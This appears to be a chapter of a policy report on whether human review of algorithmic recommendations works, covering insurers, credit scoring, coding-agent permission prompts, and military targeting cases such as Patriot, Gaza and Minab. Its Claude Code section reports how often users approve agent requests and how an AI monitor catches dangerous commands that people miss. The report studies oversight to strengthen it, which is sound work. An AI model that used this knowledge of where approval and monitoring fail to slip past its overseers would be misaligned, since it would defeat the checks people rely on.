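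UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies this. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve a stay but cannot refuse one. Doubtful cases go to about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharge and to help set the date of their next review of whether the stay is still necessary.

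Even if all of this is true, the tool still affects who loses coverage. A coordinator who reviews a patient on day 17 may refer the case to a physician that day, but one who waits until day 24 gives the patient another week. Each physician could decide carefully and independently, and the estimate would still help determine which patients came up for a decision and when. UnitedHealth says that coordinators make the final decision on the schedule.

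The coordinators' freedom to depart from the projected length of stay depended on what their managers rewarded. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, cites reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to averages instead of individual patients, coordinators had more leeway with each patient, but they could keep one longer only by discharging another sooner.

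Potter, a prominent critic of the industry, traces the widely repeated "90% error rate" to the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of patients who appealed won. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that makes 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with nothing known about the other 99,800. The true share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.18% to nearly 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is likely too high, but these figures are not enough to estimate by how much. Potter gives more informative figures for all private Medicare plans in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers or outside reviewers reversed nearly one in ten of all denials.

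In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose what it had designed nH Predict to do, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff concerned, and what its internal AI Review Board had found (*Order*, 2026). The company did not have to hand over the source code. These priorities are sensible for investigating whether human review was real, since the code would not reveal the 1% target. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. That comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes when a new manager took over.

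The remaining claims are about a contract. The court has to determine whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The wording covers who decides, but not the evidence they see, the time they take or the targets they work under. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

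### When a credit score is already the decision

European law has dealt more directly with advice that a person merely passes on. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This rule seems easy to avoid by having a person sign the decision. Wilson and colleagues point out that even a nominal human role can deprive people of the law's protection.

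The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, partly closed this loophole. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving a poor report from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the company had calculated her score, it explained its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

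The Court of Justice asked whether there was a decision, whether it was solely automated, and whether it affected OQ significantly. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. On the effect, it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the decision. It makes no difference if a bank employee then signs the refusal, because no person took part in calculating the score that determined the outcome.

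The court also worried that if only the bank decided, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling puts the duty on the company that has the information. It doesn't outlaw credit scores. Automated decisions remain lawful if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, provided certain safeguards apply.

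In February 2025 the same court went further in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that the company must explain which of the person's data it used and how, in terms the person can understand, and that a bare formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Britain, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has loosened its limits on automated decisions. But its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not count as such involvement.

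The EU may yet change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package to simplify digital rules. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop those changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the states' agreed position on 21 October. The states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article remains in force.

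The reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling provides a usable test for military specifications, although data protection law does not govern strikes. The cell can log how often the planners' three choices match the software's top three. If they match on 95 days out of 100, the specification should treat the ranking as the decision and apply the requirements for evidence, a named person and review to it. High agreement might only mean that the ranking is good. The test shows where the decision takes place, but somebody still has to find out whether the decision is right.

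### Permission requests from AI agents

An AI agent that writes software can delete files or publish secrets, so many such products ask the user for approval before each risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests.

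That could be harmless if nearly all requests were safe, so Anthropic measured the *catch rate*, the share of wrong machine recommendations that reviewers reject. It hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request showed a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A separate AI model that checks each action, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

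The testers did worst on the commands that auto mode missed, which were the ones where they were needed. They refused six of the 116 commands it let through, about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. Presumably, the commands that auto mode wrongly passes also look innocent to people. Requiring both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, a change it made in August 2026. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different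 work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it begins, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections will be matters of taste, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch errors. But it does show that people who approve almost every individual request will engage with a larger question while their answer can still change the work. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that adding a person to an AI system tended to help where the person alone had better judgment than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. As software improves at a narrow task, the case for having someone approve each output gets weaker, and the person's time is better spent on the plan, the bounds and the cases where they have information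 the software lacks.

### Why the requirements failed

The suppliers of these products all included a person. The problems came from matters that the requirement did not cover or that changed after it was written.

Epic could test its model, but not with every hospital's combination of threshold, patients and staff. A hospital that relied on Epic's accuracy figures was therefore relying on a test of a slightly different system from the one it had installed. A specification can address this by requiring an acceptance test on the customer's own data at the customer's own setting, and another test whenever either changes. The pandemic figures suggest also requiring a test when alerts per patient rise by a set amount, such as 25%, to catch changes that nobody made deliberately.

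Exceptions cause trouble more slowly. In Claude Code, users can write a rule that lets a certain type of command run without asking. Each rule saves time and may be reasonable. But by June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one such rule, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on, even if the user agreed to them earlier. The planning cell could similarly limit its exceptions to the 20-minute review by letting each one expire and suspending all of them whenever the commander declares a higher level of risk.

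Speed targets are harder to see because they are seldom in the specification. One part of a company writes the rule that a doctor must decide, another writes the scorecard that counts decisions, and employees hear about the scorecard every month. A specification writer who cares about review time therefore has to ask how superiors will judge the reviewers. In the cell, officers will not keep to a 20-minute minimum review time for long if their evaluations list the number of strikes they approved.

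Finally, each party can believe that another is doing the checking. SCHUFA left the decision to the bank, which could not see how the score was calculated. Epic left the tuning to hospitals, some of which presumably bought the model to avoid such work. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert may assume that the hospital tested the model, the hospital may assume that Epic did, and Epic may assume that the nurse will examine the patient. The remedy is to record, for each check, who performs it, what they need to see, and who would notice if they stopped.

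### What carries over to war

Conditions in an insurance office differ from those in a military headquarters, mostly in ways that make a targeting cell harder to oversee.

| Condition | Hospital, insurer or bank | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Thousands to millions | Few, and from other places or earlier wars |
| Learning the outcome | Usually possible, through a diagnosis, a repayment or an appeal | Often late, partial or impossible |
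| People who can contest a decision | Patients, borrowers, their doctors and lawyers | Almost nobody before a strike, and few afterwards |
| Deliberate deception | Some fraud | An enemy who studies the system |
| Control over reviewers | Managers' targets and professional rules | Orders, drill and military law |

The Michigan researchers could expose the sepsis model's weakness because they knew the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays. The planning cell approves only about 180 strikes a month. If one strike in 200 hits a harmless building, there is a 41% chance that a given month contains no such error. If assessors discover only half of these errors, the chance that they find none in a month rises to 64%. A commander could easily take a month with no reported errors as proof that the checks work.

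Appeals revealed many of the insurers' errors, but slowly and for only a few patients. Families near the warehouse have no similar way to appeal, and a person killed by mistake cannot appeal at all. The military therefore has to look for its own mistakes, for instance by having an independent officer re-examine a random sample of approved targets.

The advice to tune a model on local data is weaker in war because the enemy can deceive the model. A hospital's patients may change, but they do not try to stay below the model's threshold. An enemy who learns that trucks outside at night raise a building's score can park trucks outside a school, or keep them away from a real depot. Local testing is still worthwhile, but the testers need to include people whose job is to fool the software, and a good result does not stay valid for long.

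Other lessons still apply despite these differences, because they depend on how people and organisations work. Repetition wears down attention in clinics and in programmers' offices, and nothing suggests that military personnel are exempt. The size of the effect may differ, since an officer who knows that an approval may kill someone has more reason to look closely than a tester checking someone else's code, but may also be far more tired. The lesson about the upstream score applies almost unchanged, because a planner cannot choose an option they never see, whatever the stakes. The same is true of the finding that a second check performs poorly when it relies on the same information as the first.

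Armed forces also have some advantages. They can train a whole team together, fail those who do not meet the standard and remove an unqualified officer from the post the same day, whereas a hospital can rarely spare its doctors for a week to practise with a new alert. Soldiers rehearse rare events, including calling a halt, and many units hold candid debriefings after an operation. Headquarters do not earn money from each strike they approve, and a commander can order a slower pace, whereas Cigna's doctors could not hire the 70 colleagues that a five-minute review would have required.

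Disciplined teams, however, pursue a bad performance target as efficiently as a good one. If a commander demands 100 nominations an hour, a well-drilled team will probably deliver them, and a junior officer has less freedom than a hospital doctor to ignore the system or complain to an outside regulator. Whether military discipline improves on the civilian record therefore depends largely on what commanders measure and reward. They can expect more well-founded refusals if they reward officers for them, but counting only approved strikes will encourage officers to approve.

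## Cases from war: Patriot, Gaza and Minab

Armed forces publish far less about their errors than American insurers have had to reveal in lawsuits, though British and American officials investigated the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and published their main findings. Most of what the public knows about Israeli targeting software in Gaza comes from anonymous officers. The Pentagon has nearly finished a report on the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, but does not appear to have released it by early December 2026.

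### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a battery fired at a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot detected a radar locking on to the aircraft, fired at the source and hit a Patriot radar, without hurting anyone.

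Patriot's software classifies each object by its speed, height and course. The battery also sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The British defence ministry's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Tornado's descent towards the battery fitted the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery received no answer to its query. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

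On the available evidence, a person therefore approved the attack. The main problem was the profile, which covered many of the world's anti-radiation missiles because nobody had narrowed it to those Iraq might fire. The crew's training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. The battery was also working alone because the equipment to link it to its headquarters was still in transit. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

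The Hornet was lost in a different way, which Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado shootdown, crews kept their launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When the displays showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The officer meant to prepare for a decision about whether to fire, but the battery was in auto-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without a further human decision.

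The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in January 2005. It found that the radio identification system had performed poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries received too little information from the rest of the air-defence network. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught operators to trust the software. Automatic operation makes sense under heavy missile attack, but Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in that war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

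With so many friendly aircraft flying, if the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The proportion was probably far higher for anti-radiation missile alarms, because aircraft usually launch those missiles and the Iraqi air force did not fly in the war. On 23 March, though, nobody could have been sure that it would stay grounded.

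The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That would have helped with the Hornet, but alone it would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew already had control and their display identified the aircraft as a missile. The fault lay in the outermost loop, where engineers and commanders set the classification rules. A test could have exposed it by flying friendly aircraft past a battery on their normal routes home, with some transponders off, and counting how many the software classified as missiles.

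John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had revealed misclassified tracks before the war, but neither the software nor the training had been adequately fixed. A requirement to test therefore also has to state who must act on a bad result and what the battery may not do until they have acted.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

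The best-known claims about AI in Gaza come from the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*. In November 2023, he described Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In April 2024, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, he described Lavender, which rates how likely individuals are to be militants.

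According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved wide use of the list after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

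The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that military rules require an analyst to examine each target independently.

The two sides are partly describing different things. The military described its procedures and the tool's purpose, while the officers described what they did during certain weeks of the war. A database that combines several sources into a rating could fit both descriptions. Analysts could also have been required to examine each target independently and have spent 20 seconds on each.

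Several points are now better supported. Israel acknowledges that both tools exist, and described them in a June 2024 statement as aids to analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said on the record that a targeting system used in the 2021 Gaza war produced 100 targets a day, compared with the 50 a year that staff had once produced. In December 2024, the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said it had followed the law.

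But no public record yet shows how long reviewers typically spent, how accurate Lavender was in use, or which deaths followed from its output. The 20-second figure still rests on the testimony of people who were there, which is serious evidence. The *Guardian* also published accounts from the same six officers, so its report does not independently corroborate the figure.

If the officers' figures are right, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked, or 10%, were marked wrongly. Confirming that a target is a man catches only the errors that involve women, so every man wrongly marked would pass, however long the officer spent on the check. A better check would have needed different evidence as well as more time. Checking all 37,000 files would have taken about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each, or a month of eight-hour days for 50 people, compared with about 206 hours at 20 seconds each.

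The officers also described faults in the outer loops. One said that Lavender's training data had included civil defence workers because "Hamas operative" was defined loosely. If so, a reviewer who checked such a worker's file against the model's criteria would have found a match. Sources also said that time could pass between an alert that a man had come home and the strike on the house, and that some strikes killed a family after the man had left. In the STPA map, this is an approval that lasted too long.

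In the officers' account, the failures began in the outermost loop, with the definition of a militant, the cut-off score and the number of civilian deaths that commanders would accept. The approving officer saw a name and a rating, and perhaps had access to more information but no time to open it. A written definition and an audit of a sample by people who had not built the model could have exposed the training error. If Israel kept a log of how long each file stayed open and made it available, the log would settle the dispute over whether officers spent about 20 seconds on each target.

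### Minab: the strike and the site

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm, reports at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a toll of 182.

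The site's history is well documented in public sources. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. A *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes murals on the wall between the school and the base, and the school's years of activity online.

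The strike also hit at least six other buildings in the adjacent compound. Nothing public suggests that the weapon selected the school as its target. According to The New York Times (2026), the military's preliminary inquiry blamed outdated targeting data, so the missiles seem to have gone where people sent them, which in the planning cell's terms means that loop 1 worked. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) nevertheless reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

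The missiles were almost certainly American. Footage showed a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, and the preliminary inquiry and a UN mission both pointed to US forces. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility.

### What officials say about the cause

The fullest account of what went wrong is Bloomberg's September 2026 report, which relies on officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though the headline overstates the summary. The officials listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes.

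Military databases had listed the site as an IRGC facility for years. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, so for almost seven years the correction did not reach the entry that planners used. Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter dated 24 July that also mentions the analyst's concern and says that the school was on preselected lists of "verified" targets.

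The preselection weakens the excuse of speed. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the first day, which had more than 1,000 targets, left staff drastically less time to finalise each one than in earlier wars. But a building on a list drawn up beforehand can be properly checked before the day of the attack. The school's playground had been visible for nine years, though nobody has said publicly how long the list had been ready.

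Most of the people whose job was to raise such questions had gone. According to the same account, Defense Secretary Hegseth's orders cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20. The team at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. One person could not have properly reviewed 1,000 targets in a day, but more staff would have helped only if they had checked sources other than the database.

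### How much AI had to do with it

Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir, which builds the software, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

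Both statements could be true. The staff assumed that the software checked the age and consistency of records, but the supplier did not consider this its job, so no part of the system guaranteed that it was done. Contracts between loops should reveal such gaps. If the screen had been required to list what the software had *not* checked, the staff would have seen the gap during routine use.

Three anonymous sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". They thought that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

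The account that the system gave repeated warnings is hard to reconcile with the account that staff were waiting for a warning that never came. The two may concern different software or different alerts. An alert that a record is old needs only a date, while an alert that a record conflicts with other evidence needs a person or a system to look at the building. Alternatively, one set of sources may be wrong or may be protecting colleagues. The inquiry should settle this if it is ever published.

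The right requirement depends on whether the software gave a warning. If it gave none, the specification needed to require one. If it gave a warning that people could dismiss, the software would already have met that requirement, and the cell needed a block that stopped an old record from going forward until a named person had checked it.

This kind of error can happen without AI. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had worked out the wrong location for it. Reviewers checked the target against databases of places to avoid, but the checks all relied on the same incomplete data, which still lacked the embassy's new address three years after it had moved. An intelligence officer who suspected a mistake telephoned colleagues before the attack, but these doubts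 reached nobody with the power to stop it.

The Minab strike probably depended on the stale entry but could probably have happened without AI. AI may still have made the strike more likely by letting the force approve targets faster than people could check them, and by giving staff a reason to think a check had happened. This is a plausible reading of the anonymous officials' accounts, but no named official appears to have endorsed it. The evidence does not support a claim that Maven picked the school, and Pentagon officials insist that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself.

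### Washington's position and the UN mission's findings

President Trump first said that Iran had hit the school. An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose".

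Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The investigators had already submitted their findings in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the delay since then reflected failures going back years and involving several layers. Another official told the network that Central Command had "locked down" the investigation. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections.

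On 17 September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, that there was no evidence of military use, and that US forces attacked despite being aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The mission considered this recklessness, which is worse than negligence. The State Department said it did not find the report credible.

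The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Leaks from the Pentagon's inquiry focus instead on an old record of a naval facility. Both accounts could be correct, since a report about a commander would have seemed more believable if the database still listed the building as military. But they imply different fixes, because a tip about one man's whereabouts goes out of date within hours, and a 90-day limit would not catch that.

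Lawyers disagree more about how blameworthy the inadequate check was than about whether it was inadequate. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which breaks the law of war whether or not anyone was reckless. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case for war crimes convincing. CNN's claim about dismissed warnings matters because a commander who clicked past an alert about the age of this record would be much closer to recklessness than one whose screen showed nothing unusual.

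### Central Command's changes

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts get more open-source material, and staff must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

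Much of this response is sensible, even though it adds more AI after a failure that officials partly attribute to reliance on AI. Software can compare thousands of entries with recent images without tiring, and it can find things like a football pitch inside a supposed naval base. Open sources would also have helped, since the school had a website. The changes work best for choosing which entries a person looks at first. They would work badly if staff treated the lack of a flag as proof that a target is military, which is roughly what some of them reportedly did in February.

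A problem that is harder to fix is that Maven cannot correct the main intelligence database. If Maven flags a clinic that the database still lists as a barracks, the analyst who sees the flag drops the target, but the database entry stays the same. A planner at another headquarters, or one working from an exported list, can pick the same building a month later. This would repeat what happened in 2019, when someone noticed the change and recorded it where it could not affect the entry.

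The missing requirement is that a credible doubt recorded in any connected system shall suspend the entry in the main database within a stated time, such as an hour, until a named analyst resolves it. A tester can check this by recording a doubt about a fictitious building and then trying to nominate that building as a target from somewhere else. Whoever writes the requirement also has to list the systems that are not connected, because the 2019 note was in one of them.

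### What an approver at the end can repair

| Case | Where the fault began | What the final approver could see | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Classification rules too broad for the threat from Iraq | An apparent anti-radiation missile, no reply to the radio query, about a minute to act | Tests with friendly aircraft on normal routes, and a duty to fix what they show |
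| Hornet, 2003 | Auto-fire mode, combined with an order meant as preparation | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A rehearsal showing what "ready" does in each mode |
| Gaza, according to the anonymous officers | Definition of a militant, cut-off score, accepted civilian deaths | A marked name, for about 20 seconds | Independent audit of a sample; a log of review times |
| Minab, according to leaks and satellite images | A site record that was years out of date | Not public; presumably a military site on a list of verified targets | An age limit that blocks old entries; corrections that reach the main database |

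In the Tornado and Minab cases, and in Gaza if the officers are right, a person approved the attack after an outer loop had classified the target. That person checked whether the strike matched the record, and found that it did.

More review time alone would not have been enough. Suppose ten of 1,000 approved targets are no longer military. An approver who sees only the database entry will catch almost none of them, whether the review takes one minute or twenty, because nothing in the entry is inconsistent. If the approver also sees a recent image that reveals the building's present use in eight cases out of ten, the number of wrong strikes falls from ten to about two, even if the review takes only a few minutes.

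A final approval can correct an error made in an outer loop, but only if the approver has information that did not come from that loop. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have got such information from a working link to headquarters, or by waiting a few seconds for the aircraft to turn, though a crew that waits when the threat is a real missile may not survive. In Minab, the information was publicly available online.

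The Hornet case is the only one in the table where a real approval step would probably have helped. The officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending to fire, and a separate command to engage would have left time for the false track to disappear. Adding an approval step is the right remedy when nobody decided to fire, but when the fault is a bad record, the money for another approver would be better spent on an analyst who checks the entries.

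## Testing whether the oversight works

A recent image helps only if the approving officer looks at it and acts on what it shows. Commanders need to know how often that happens. The override rate is the easiest figure for them to collect, but it does not measure this.

### Two officers with the same override rate

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Officer A rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 38 of the 950 sound ones. Officer B also rejects 68 recommendations in total, but only 10 of the wrong ones.

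| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 38 of 950 | 58 of 950 |
| Override rate | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Errors let through | 20 | 40 |

These officers look the same in a log that records only approvals and rejections, just as similar override rates for hospital alerts hid very different numbers of mistakes. Overall accuracy is no better as a measure of oversight, because Officer A makes the right decision in 94.2% of cases, while a clerk who approved everything would be right in 95% and let through all 50 errors.

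Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of *signal detection*, in which an overseer looks for signs of trouble and intervenes once the evidence seems strong enough. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell wrong cases from sound ones and how readily they reject anything. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

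The false rejection rate is the share of sound recommendations that the officer rejects. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Officer A has a d′ of 2.0 and Officer B has a d′ of 0.7. An officer who rejected cases at random would have a d′ of zero.

If a commander orders officers to be stricter, d′ may not change. If Officer A rejected 10% of sound recommendations instead of 4%, the same d′ would imply a catch rate of about 76%. Officer A would catch eight more errors but block 57 more sound strikes. Better evidence, such as a newer image, can raise the catch rate without blocking more sound strikes, so a test should report both the catch rate and the share of sound recommendations rejected.

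It should also report them by type of error. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a 60% catch rate would be very poor if the 20 missed errors included every case of a building with a family inside.

### Experiments on wrong advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people into obvious mistakes, and that training, design and procedures can reduce it. Several experiments have tried to measure the effect in military settings.

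The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), reports a 2022 survey experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice, labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

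People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for those with a little more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible, but the switching rate has the same weakness as the override rate, because it includes both people who wrongly abandoned a correct answer and people who corrected a mistake. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

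*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a robot's advice gave no information about the correct answer. The participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

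When the robot disagreed, participants in the laboratory reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Online participants reversed theirs 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Its human appearance made little difference, since participants reversed their answer 65.1% of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

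Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful, and they want tests on people with relevant expertise. The participants also could not check anything, because the symbol had vanished and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. An approving officer who can reopen an image or phone an analyst should do better, but the experiment gives reason to worry about an officer who can do neither.

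Holbrook and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, making people think before they see the AI's advice. A cell could try this by hiding the software's score in half of its test cases until the officer has recorded a first judgement, then comparing the catch rates in the two halves.

### When people improve on the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but it averaged 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

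The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for several tasks. In sorting bird images, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

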